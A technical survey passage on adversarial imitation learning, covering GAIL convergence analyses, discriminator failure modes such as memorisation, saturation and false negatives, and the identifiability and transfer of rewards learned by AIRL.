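Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, apply control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a desired state, to GAIL itself. They let the learning rate shrink towards zero and follow the functions D and π directly, ignoring the networks that represent them. Rewritten for D as defined above, their equations are

dD/dt = ρ_E(s, a)/D − ρ_π(s, a)/(1 − D)
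dπ/dt = ρ_π(s) · A(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s) is the total weight of state s in the policy's occupancy measure. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s, counting later rewards and the entropy bonus.

In the desired state, π equals the expert's policy and D equals 1/2. The discriminator's equation is zero there, so D stays constant. The policy's equation is zero only if no action has an advantage. With D at 1/2, every step earns the same reward, so all advantages are zero if there is no entropy term. An entropy term adds reward for actions that lead to states where the expert behaves more randomly, so the policy drifts away from the expert's. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL with an entropy term cannot converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

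The theorem concerns where the equilibrium lies, and the shift can be small. In the two-action example, with the reward −log(1 − D) and a fully refitted discriminator, an entropy weight of λ = 0.1 moves the equilibrium from 80% A to 76%. A weight of 0.001, which Ho and Ermon used on Reacher, moves it to 79.96%. The policy can still settle at the new equilibrium. The shift does not by itself make training oscillate, so the theorem leaves the oscillation largely unexplained.

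The second half of the analysis is more useful for explaining oscillation. Luo and colleagues cut every walk to a single step, so the policy no longer affects which states it visits and each state-action pair evolves separately. They then add a controller with one term for the discriminator and one for the policy. The discriminator term, −k(D − 1/2), pulls D towards 1/2, and the policy term cancels the drift at the desired state. They prove that the controlled system converges to the expert if it starts close enough and the constants satisfy certain inequalities.

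Their equations also show where friction comes from. Let δ be D − 1/2, and let q be the policy's probability of an action minus the expert's. For small deviations, and with a remaining constant in the policy's controller set to zero, the equations reduce to

dδ/dt = −2c q − (8cE + k) δ
dq/dt = 2c δ − (cλ/E) q

where c is the probability of the state and E is the expert's probability of the action. The terms with 2c are the rotation from the one-number game: an overused action lowers D, and a low D makes the policy use the action less. Everything else is friction. A discriminator that can adjust each pair separately has some friction of its own, 8cE, but this is weak for actions that the expert rarely takes. It is 6.4c for an action with E = 0.8 and 0.08c for one with E = 0.01. The controller adds the same k to all of them. The entropy term also damps the policy, so it steadies the loop at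 the same time as it displaces the resting point.

### What the penalty changed in practice

The policy's half of the controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which the algorithm is trying to learn. C-GAIL therefore uses only the discriminator's half and subtracts (k/2)(D − 1/2)² from the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one-step walks. The penalty vanishes at D = 1/2, so it cannot remove the displacement that entropy causes. If the penalty helps, it probably does so by damping the loop, or by shrinking the reward differences between actions and so slowing the policy's changes.

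They added the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic on five MuJoCo tasks, with four demonstrations and five training runs per task. The first two columns give the final return with its standard deviation. The last two give the number of updates, in millions, needed to reach 95% of the return.

| Task | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty | Updates, no penalty | Updates, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
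| HalfCheetah | 5098 ± 63 | 5102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 3521 ± 37 | 3586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 3268 ± 1301 | 4239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Walker | 4559 ± 303 | 5913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

With the penalty, the spread between runs fell on every task, which was the most consistent change. Oscillation within a run also fell, by a factor of about ten on Ant and more than three on Walker. On Reacher, the unpenalised method's return kept spiking after reaching the expert's level, but the penalised method's did not. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10 with ordinary GAIL and found that each value reduced the oscillation, so the method doesn't seem to need careful tuning.

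They also compared the states the policy visits with those the expert visits, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of points must move to become the other. Towards the end of training, this distance was less than half as large with the penalty as without it on all five tasks. A smaller distance is better evidence of convergence to the expert than a high return, because an imitator can outscore its expert without matching its behaviour. In a test on a GAIL variant with a diffusion-based discriminator, the penalty lowered the imitator's score on Ant from 5143 to 4207, close to the expert's 4228.

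Steadier training did not always lead to good imitation. On the Atari game Pong, where the expert scored 21, the penalty halved the spread between runs, but the average score rose only from −1.7 to 0.3. On Seaquest, the penalised version scored slightly lower than plain GAIL.

### Proofs of global convergence

Luo and colleagues' proof assumes that training starts near the equilibrium and that each walk has one step. Two papers from 2020 show that the policy approaches the best achievable match even from a distant start and on walks of any length. They measure progress with essentially the same distance d used in GAIL's derivation, with the rewards limited to a permitted class. Earlier work had mostly shown only that GAIL reaches a stationary point, where the gradients are zero but the policy may still be poor.

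The difficulty, as Guan and colleagues explain, is that convergence proofs for policy gradient methods assume a fixed objective, and here the objective changes with every update of the reward. In their algorithm, the discriminator takes K gradient steps from a random start, the policy takes one step, and the cycle repeats T times. For the simplest of their policy updates, they bound the average excess of d over its minimum by terms of the order of

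1/((1 − γ)³ √T) + e^(−(1−γ)² K)

plus errors from finite samples. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Their version of TRPO needs eight times as much, or four times with an entropy term, which also changes the objective.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that varies smoothly with its parameters, and an environment in which the policy's distribution over states soon stops depending on where it started. Its main assumption is that the objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at least as steeply as some parabola. Each policy therefore has exactly one best discriminator. The one-number game lacks this property because its objective, xy, is a straight line in y. Subtracting y²/2 supplies the curvature and also produces the friction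 term −0.1y, so assuming strong concavity amounts to assuming friction.

The objective is not normally concave in the weights of a neural network discriminator. Guan and colleagues reply that a suitable penalty makes it strongly concave and that practitioners often use one. But the penalty must outweigh the network's own curvature, and their guarantee lets the policy fall short of the expert by up to ε plus the largest value of the penalty. A penalty strong enough to secure convergence may therefore allow the policy to match the expert poorly.

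GAIL also differs from the algorithm in the proof. At γ = 0.99, the exponent in the second term is K/10,000, apart from a constant, so the bound may become informative only after tens of thousands of discriminator steps per round, whereas GAIL takes one. GAIL also reuses the same few expert recordings throughout training, while the algorithm in the proof draws new expert data at every discriminator step.

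In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) come closer to practice in one respect, by having the policy and the reward each take a single step per round. They prove that after T rounds the gap to the expert falls as 1/√T, apart from a bias due to the penalty. The policy and the reward are both two-layer neural networks, and the proof makes them so wide that they behave almost like linear functions of their weights. The required width grows as T⁶, and T⁶ is over 10¹⁶ for the 500 rounds that Ho and Ermon used on Walker.

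Zhang and colleagues also assume that the environment's dynamics have a particular linear structure, and that every policy during training visits the expert's states often enough to keep the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the policy's bounded. An untrained walker badly violates the second condition because it falls within a few steps and almost never reaches the states of a steady gait.

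Both guarantees concern averages over the run. Guan and colleagues bound the average error across rounds. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random before each walk and follows it to the end. An average can match the expert even if none of the policies in it do. Suppose the discriminator in the two-action example trains on all past policies pooled, as it roughly does with a replay buffer, and the policy always exploits it fully. The share of A in the pool runs 50%, 75%, 83%, 63%, 70%, 75%, 79%, 81%, 72% and gradually approaches 80%, yet every policy after the first plays only A or only B. Neither theorem guarantees that the last policy, kept on its own, resembles the expert.

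The proofs don't conflict with Luo and colleagues' result. A run can satisfy a bound on its average while its individual policies circle the equilibrium, and a bound on d allows the small displacement that an entropy term causes.

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) gives a more recent but narrower result. Its method first trains a policy without a discriminator, then refines it adversarially. The paper argues that this refinement preserves what the policy has learned if the discriminator stays near its optimum and the policy's updates are small and clipped, and it claims convergence only to nearby stationary points. Starting from a good policy is sensible, since most guarantees for adversarial training hold near the equilibrium. Small updates alone are not enough, because even infinitely small steps go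 round in circles in the one-number game. The result therefore depends heavily on the discriminator staying near its optimum, which training has to ensure.

### Value estimates that trail the reward

So far the policy has responded to the discriminator's current scores. In a task with many steps, the policy also needs Q(s, a), the discounted sum of later rewards. Many methods estimate Q with a value network that they keep throughout the run. Discriminator-Actor-Critic recomputes the stored rewards with the latest discriminator, but its value network has still learned from rewards from earlier discriminators.

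Suppose the walker can choose between two gaits. The first earns 0.69 a step and the second 0.65, so with γ = 0.99 they are worth 69 and 65. The discriminator retrains and lowers its output for the first gait from 0.50 to 0.45. This cuts the reward −log(1 − D) to 0.60 and the gait's true value to 60. The value network, however, updates each estimate by adding one step of new reward to its own old estimate for the next state, discounted by γ. A full pass over the states therefore removes only 1% of the error. After n passes, the estimate for the first gait is 60 + 9 × 0.99ⁿ, and it takes 59 passes to drop below 65. Until then, the policy continues to favour a gait that already earns less. (A language model that learns directly from one score per finished answer has no value network to fall behind, though its judge can still trail the policy.)

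A lag like this can undo the effect of friction. In the damped version of the one-number game, y loses a tenth of its value each round. If the generator responds to an old value of y, the pair still spirals inwards with a delay of ten rounds but spirals outwards with a delay of eleven. A discriminator that changes more slowly gives the value network more time to catch up, but also gives the policy more time to exploit each version of the reward.

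Neither of the global proofs covers a value network that lags behind the changing reward. Guan and colleagues estimate Q from new walks scored with the current reward. Zhang and colleagues retrain their value network from its initial weights in every round, for a number of steps that grows with its width. Their bound has a separate term for the average error of the value estimates. Wider networks shrink this term, but more rounds do not. Stale estimates would add to it, so a value network that never caught up would leave an error that longer training could not remove.

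## What does a discriminator learn from few demonstrations or irrelevant cues?

In practice, the discriminator is a network trained on a limited set of recordings, although the convergence proofs mostly treat it as a way to compare how often the expert and the policy visit each state. Its labels record where each example came from, not whether the behaviour was good. Any feature that separates the two sources lowers its loss, such as a steadier grip, a darker gripper or the position of a block in one recording. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the reward should be high for the desired behaviour, but training makes it high for the expert and low for the agent.

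Early in training the difference hardly matters, because an untrained policy fails in obvious ways. As the policy improves, task features predict less well whether behaviour came from the policy or the demonstrations, and the discriminator can lower its loss further only by using the remaining differences. It may memorise the demonstrations, separate the two sources so completely that the reward becomes flat, or rely on cues irrelevant to the task.

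### Memorising the demonstrations

Suppose the reference set holds 100 recordings of a robot arm lifting a red block, each starting from a different arrangement of objects. The discriminator trains on the same 100 recordings in every round, while the policy keeps producing new ones. A large enough discriminator can memorize all 100 arrangements. Its output then approaches 1 on or very near the memorized recordings and falls towards 0 elsewhere, so an equally good lift from a new arrangement gets almost no reward.

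A discriminator that has learned the task should score held-out demonstrations as highly as the ones it trained on. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) tested this on a block-lifting task with 25 held-out human demonstrations. The GAIL discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but was below 0.5 on the held-out ones, so it classed unfamiliar human behaviour as the agent's. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) found the same pattern on another lifting task. The GAIL discriminator kept recognising its training demonstrations throughout the run, but the share of held-out expert states it classed as expert fell.

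These results seem to conflict with GAIL's success on four thinned-out walking demonstrations. The type of input probably explains much of the difference. The walker's discriminator received joint positions, velocities and torques, nearly all of which the policy can influence. The lifting discriminators received camera images, which contain many more details that can identify a recording. A small reference set is therefore riskier when each example contains a lot of incidental detail. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* adds that adversarial losses depend heavily on how well the teacher's samples cover the task, and that efforts to use fewer samples make the problem worse.

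### Saturation

A discriminator can also fail by being too accurate. If it gives every policy output the same low score, better attempts score no higher than worse ones, and in episodes of fixed length the policy's updates are only noise.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, showed how quickly this can happen. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), in which a simulated humanoid learns from recorded motion and the discriminator judges pairs of successive states. They trained a walking policy on 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, froze it, and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its output on the policy's motions dropped to zero. They relate this to Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem that a perfect classifier exists for two distributions that don't overlap, or that each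 fill only a thin slice of the space.

The experiment shows that a perfect discriminator was possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. AMP updates the policy between discriminator updates, and its full walking runs used 60 million samples, twelve times as many as the most trained policy in the test. AMP also worked well in the same paper, with a lower average pose error than the paper's non-adversarial method on four of six motions and an equal error on a fifth. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the constant change in the discriminator's inputs may prevent saturation, but leave the question open.

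*A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021) calls the problem "reward signal vanishing" and attributes it to over-training the discriminator. It also describes the opposite case, in which an under-trained discriminator can't identify the policy's motions, so the policy earns good scores for poor imitation and stops improving. An output near 1/2 may therefore mean either that imitation has succeeded or that the discriminator has learned very little.

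A discriminator's accuracy can be near chance because the agent matches the expert or because the discriminator has learned little. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL in simulation to play a robotic version of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg magnetically to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60%, close to the 50% that theory predicts for a perfect match, yet the agent played badly and drifted passively towards the centre. They then tested what the discriminator had learned by varying only the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert moves. Its output, D, fell steadily with distance, as it should, but only from 0.52 to 0.50. With the reward −log(1 − D), staying close to the ball would earn 0.74 a step instead of 0.69.

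Sohm and colleagues warn that this small difference may not explain the poor play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres a second, while the agent could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. If speed had separated them fully, the discriminator's accuracy should have been close to 100%. But the training procedure stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's moves exceeded 75%, which may have kept the overall figure down. Either way, accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the reward is. *TAD* (2026), a paper on training robot policies from a teacher's trajectories, also considers cases where discriminator accuracy and task success diverge.

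### Background cues and block positions

Żołna and colleagues designed their 2019 experiments to expose irrelevant cues. Two simulated robot arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer, had to lift, stack or insert objects. People controlled the arms remotely to record 100 demonstrations per task, and the discriminator judged single camera frames. The true reward, used only for evaluation, was 1 for each step in which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

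One test changed the colour of the gripper between the demonstrations and the agent's training. Another, called *lift distracted*, kept the arm's appearance the same but placed two irrelevant blocks next to the red one. GAIL did badly on the second test because its discriminator memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. A generic limit on what the network can learn is a poor remedy here, because the discriminator must use the red block's position to detect whether the arm has lifted it, while ignoring the positions of the other two.

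Their method, TRAIL, tells the discriminator which differences to ignore by example. It takes the first ten frames of each episode, from expert and agent alike. Almost nothing has happened by then, so anything that separates these frames must be irrelevant to the task. The discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ ½] · G(early frames)

where G is the usual GAIL objective, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator can tell the early frames apart at least half the time, the second term trains it to stop doing so. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance, but the designer does have to find frames that differ only in irrelevant ways.

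TRAIL also ends the agent's episodes early if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare among the examples labelled as the agent's. GAIL with early stopping, the comparison method, ends episodes in the same way but lacks the constraint on early frames. The table gives the best average reward within 12 hours of training, read approximately from learning curves. Augmentation means random changes to the images, such as cropping, rotation and shifts in brightness.

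| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift distracted | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift distracted | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Adding two irrelevant blocks cut GAIL's reward from 165 to 30 but did not hurt TRAIL. TRAIL's constraint was not enough by itself, since TRAIL scored only 10 on the harder task without augmentation. On four tasks with no deliberately added cues, TRAIL always reached the expert's level, while plain GAIL failed.

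Żołna and colleagues also trained agents on the reward that a perfect discriminator would give, 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. On the plain lifting task, these agents still earned about half of TRAIL's reward. They could learn something because their replay buffer also contained the demonstrations, so actions that led towards recorded expert states gained value. With the distractor blocks present, their reward was below 5. Part of such a method's success can therefore come from the stored demonstrations, even when the reward doesn't distinguish the agent's better attempts from its worse ones.

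Other researchers have changed how the discriminator processes images. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without recorded actions, describes one method that scores separate patches of the image and another that compares compressed representations instead of raw pixels. Both may give a more informative reward, but an irrelevant block can still reveal whether an image came from the demonstrations or the agent if a patch or the compressed representation includes it.

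### Does an irrelevant cue lose its value once the policy copies it?

Co-training seems to correct a discriminator that rewards an irrelevant cue, but only if the policy can control that cue. The policy will learn to reproduce the cue, which will then stop separating demonstrations from the policy's behavior, and the discriminator will have to find another difference.

Suppose that behaviour b and a cue z are independent of each other, in both the expert's recordings and the policy's. The odds given by the best discriminator then split into two factors:

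D/(1 − D) = [ p_E(b)/p_π(b) ] · [ p_E(z)/p_π(z) ]

Here p_E and p_π are the frequencies in the expert's and the policy's data. The first factor approaches 1 as the policy learns the expert's behaviour. The second also approaches 1 if the policy can copy the cue, but does not change if the cue is something the policy cannot copy, such as the lighting or the starting position of a block.

If the policy in the earlier example trains under lighting that is a hundred times as common in its recordings as in the expert's, the odds for actions A and B both fall by a factor of 100. Under −log(1 − D), their rewards shrink from 0.96 and 0.34 to 0.016 and 0.004. A still earns more, but the difference is about a fiftieth of what it was. The log-odds reward keeps the full difference of 1.39, but it becomes strongly negative for both actions, which encourages an agent to end the episode if it can. If that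 lighting never occurs in the expert's data, D is zero for both actions, and no way of converting D into a reward can recover the difference.

A trained network may do worse than this ideal discriminator, because once lighting alone gives it a low loss, learning how A and B differ would lower that loss only slightly.

Żołna and colleagues directly tested whether the agent's lack of control over the distractors mattered. In a variant of the distractor task, they started the agent's training episodes from block arrangements taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the distractors' positions to tell the two apart. GAIL with early stopping did much better, even though evaluation still used new random arrangements. The agent could not have made this change itself, since it doesn't choose where the blocks start.

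A policy that can control a cue won't necessarily do well either. The Klask agent could have matched the expert's speed by sending slower commands, but it didn't. A policy may also copy the cue without learning the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) argues that spurious features can draw the policy towards states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. Length and phrasing may have this effect in text, since a policy can control both.

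### When success counts as failure

The discriminator's labels cause a further problem when the policy starts to succeed. A successful episode enters the training data as a negative example because the policy produced it. Żołna and colleagues call these episodes false negatives. They are rare at first and become common late in training, when it is most important that the reward distinguish success from failure.

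With unlimited data, the damage would be modest. Suppose the policy's successes look exactly like the demonstrations, its failures look nothing like them, and a share p of its episodes succeed. The best discriminator scores each success 1/(1 + p) and each failure 0. The score for success falls from 0.91 when a tenth of episodes succeed to 0.67 when half do and 0.5 when all do, but it always stays above the score for failure. The danger is larger with a real discriminator, which is trained on a finite number of demonstrations and lowers its loss further by finding quirks that mark an episode as the expert's. The policy's successes can then score as low as its failures.

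In *Combating False Negatives*, Żołna and colleagues measured the effect in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Their discriminator takes the instruction and the complete episode as input, and the agent receives one reward at the end. As a diagnostic, they used the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples, but they never gave that reward to the agent.

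The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The full sets contain 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal and 250,000 for PutNextLocal, in which the agent must place one object next to another.

| Task and share of demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | Fake conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
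| GoToLocal, all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal, all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

On GoToLocal, removing the false negatives raised GAIL's success rate by 47 percentage points with the smallest set of demonstrations but by only one point with the largest. This fits the explanation that false negatives do the most harm when the discriminator can memorise the demonstrations. The paper says that filtering them out solved every task with an eighth of the demonstrations, but PutNextLocal reached 93.1%, short of the paper's own threshold of above 99% for solving a task.

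Fake conditioning (the last column) avoids false negatives without using the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An agent that walked to the yellow key has almost certainly failed at "go to the red ball", so the pair is a reliable negative example even if the agent completed its original instruction. A second discriminator learns to tell finished expert episodes from unfinished ones, and the agent receives the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

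The researchers also tried training a discriminator only on expert episodes, paired with right and wrong instructions. Without the second discriminator, which detects finished episodes, the agent's success rate on PutNextLocal with all demonstrations was 53.1%, compared with 99.1% when the wrong instructions were paired with the agent's episodes. They suspect that the agent exploited the discriminator's errors on behaviour missing from its training data. Adding the second discriminator, which also trains only on expert data, raised the rate to 99.6%. So the agent's own episodes were useful training data, but well-chosen negative examples could replace them.

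### Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabelled

Fake conditioning requires a task with many possible instructions. Xu and Denil propose a more general change, which is to treat the policy's episodes as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss over failures, weighted by their share, equals the average over the whole mixture minus η times the average over successes, and the demonstrations can stand in for the successes. The discriminator therefore minimises

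η E_expert[ −log D ] + max( −β, E_π[ −log(1 − D) ] − η E_expert[ −log(1 − D) ] )

The difference inside the maximum estimates the loss on failures. A true loss can't be negative, but a large network can drive the estimate below zero by overfitting, so the maximum sets a floor of −β, which allows only slightly negative values.

If the maximum is not active, the best discriminator is D = η p_E/p_π. In the example above, where a share p of episodes succeed, a success scores η/p. When η equals p, every success scores 1 instead of 1/(1 + p), so the policy no longer loses reward for succeeding more often. Xu and Denil note that η should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed. With η at 0.5 and every episode successful, a success scores 0.5, the same as in ordinary GAIL. The derivation assumes that the policy succeeds in the same way as the expert, so a new and equally good solution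 could still count as a failure.

The experiments used a simulated walker and a Jaco arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The expert, a policy trained on the true reward, supplied 50 demonstrations for the walker, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator saw images, while the policy saw the simulator's state directly. All the methods came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, plain GAIL learned nothing, GAIL with heavy augmentation made some progress, and the new method came close to the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The new method did much better, though it didn't reach the best possible performance.

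On the lifting task, the new discriminator, unlike GAIL's, continued to class all held-out expert states as successes. It classed everything as failure when η was too low and as success when η was too high, and 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil found 0.5 by search and say that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss without the maximum and also sets η to 0.5.

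The method limits how many of the policy's examples the discriminator can treat as failures, but not which features it uses to choose them. It still beat GAIL when the irrelevant objects had different shapes in the demonstrations than in training, so that shape alone was enough to tell the demonstrations from the policy's examples.

Xu and Denil also used a discriminator to protect a frozen reward model. The model had been trained on images labelled with the true reward, and policies learned to exploit its errors. One walker held a walking pose without moving, and one arm dropped the banana once its gripper was out of the camera's view. Xu and Denil trained the discriminator alongside the policy to recognise states similar to the reward model's training data. The agent received the model's reward only where the discriminator's output exceeded 0.5. On lifting, the protected reward worked about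 as well as the true one, while taking the lowest prediction from several reward models did not. When the discriminator was trained to treat all of the policy's states as negatives, performance on stacking rose at first and then declined, because the discriminator learned to reject even states where the reward model was reliable.

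## Can the learned reward be reused after training?

Training produces a policy and a discriminator. A policy learned on one body often fails on another, but a reward might transfer. If the discriminator had learned the expert's goal, it could train a new policy for a walker with a shorter leg or a maze with a moved wall. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable for this because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Every step then earns the same reward, so a new policy can't learn from it which actions are better.

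In practice, training usually stops before the discriminator's output is completely flat, but the remaining variation reflects the last differences between the expert and one particular policy. A new policy makes other mistakes, such as falling over in the first second, and the final discriminator may have seen no recent examples of those.

This loss of signal is separate from the ambiguity of rewards. GAIL loses the signal because of how its discriminator represents what it has learned, and AIRL keeps it by using a different representation. Rewards are ambiguous because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine a unique reward function. Removing this ambiguity requires extra assumptions or data.

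### Rewards that agree until the dynamics change

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. Let Φ be a potential function, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and let s′ be the state that follows s. Reward shaping replaces r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a walk that never ends, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number may alter the optimal policy.

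An imitator therefore cannot tell a shaped reward from the original by watching the expert. This does no harm as long as the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state, stay the same. Fu and colleagues give an example in which the dynamics change. From state S, an agent can take action a to reach A or action b to reach B. Both A and B lead straight back to S. The reward is 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B, so the best policy always chooses a. With potentials of 0, 1 and −1 for S, A and B, and no discounting, shaping moves the reward from leaving A or B to choosing a or b.

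| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | 1 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A, return to S | 1 | 0 |
| B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

A round trip through A earns 1 under both rewards, and a round trip through B earns −1. If the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, b is the better action under the true reward, but the shaped reward still gives 1 for a. A new policy trained on the shaped reward therefore keeps visiting B and earns a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

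Shaping causes this failure when the learned reward depends on the old dynamics. Here it does, because the table records the reward by action. If the shaped reward took the next state as an input, it would give 1 for arriving at A by either action, and the new policy would correctly choose b.

### How many rewards fit one policy?

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this exactly for an agent that maximises reward plus λ times its entropy. Such an agent takes every action with some probability,

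π(a|s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ )

where V(s) is the value of the state, counting later rewards and entropy. They prove that for any function v of the states, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes π optimal and has v as its value function, and that no other reward does both. One number per state therefore remains free. An environment with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 rewards to determine. The policy supplies 48 independent probabilities, since those in each state must add up to 1, and 16 numbers stay unknown. The expert's behaviour reveals which action it prefers in a state. It does not reveal whether the preference comes from the action's immediate reward or from where the action leads.

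*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its result determines the reward only up to shaping, and not at all on any event that the optimal policy never produces.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward is less constrained if it also depends on the next state. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 3 for the first and −1 for the second. If the dynamics change so that the first outcome occurs 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 2.6. Transitions that cannot occur, such as a step through a wall, can have any reward, and those rewards matter if a later change to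 the environment makes the transitions possible.

Whether ambiguity in the learned reward is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues call a source of data sufficient for a use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. Demonstrations from one environment can be sufficient for training a policy in that environment but not in another. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data.

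Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the three-state example, an expert would choose a before the swap and b after it, which rules out the shaped reward in the table. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the required difference between the two environments as a "value-distinguishing" assumption.

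Some pairs of environments do not meet this requirement. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments fail to identify the reward when a potential in one changes the reward in the same way as a potential in the other. This happens in the three-state example, where the agent alternates between S and the other two states both before and after the swap. The following reward, which depends only on the state the agent is leaving, fits the expert in both cases.

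| State | True reward | Alternating reward |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 5 |
| A | 1 | −4 |
| B | −1 | −6 |

Round trips again earn 1 through A and −1 through B. But if a new environment lets the agent wait in S, the alternating reward is 5 for every step it waits, and a policy trained on that reward never leaves S.

A learned reward that differs from the true reward only by a constant can still be unsafe to reuse if the agent can end an episode. A positive constant brings back the incentive to prolong the episode, and a negative one brings back the incentive to end it early.

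### How AIRL stores a reward

AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ]

The network learns only f. The algorithm fills in π(a|s), the probability that the current policy gives to the action. AIRL's log-odds reward then simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus. An earlier proposal applied the same formula to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that this version learned very poorly, because estimates from whole trajectories are noisy and the discriminator easily overfits. AIRL therefore scores single steps.

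When the policy matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can equal 1/2 only if exp f equals the policy's probability, so f must be log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. This means f still ranks the actions, even though D is the same for all of them. In the earlier example of an expert who chooses A 80% of the time, f is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. A new policy trained on f with the same entropy bonus also learns to choose A 80% of the time.

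If the expert maximises reward plus entropy with λ = 1, then log π_E equals Q − V, the advantage function. This advantage is the reward with v = 0 in the family that Cao and colleagues describe. An agent trained on it does not need to look ahead, because the advantage already includes everything that follows from an action in the training environment.

For the same reason, it transfers badly. In the three-state example the expert nearly always chooses a, so f is close to 0 for a, strongly negative for b, and exactly 0 for the only action available in A and B. A policy trained on this f still prefers a after the swap. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics.

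The formula also assumes that the expert has a nonzero probability of taking each action, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The documentation for the imitation library's implementation, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, accordingly requires a stochastic expert policy.

### Restricting the reward to states

A disentangled reward yields the same optimal policy as the true one even when the dynamics change. To learn one, the full version of AIRL splits f into two networks:

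f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

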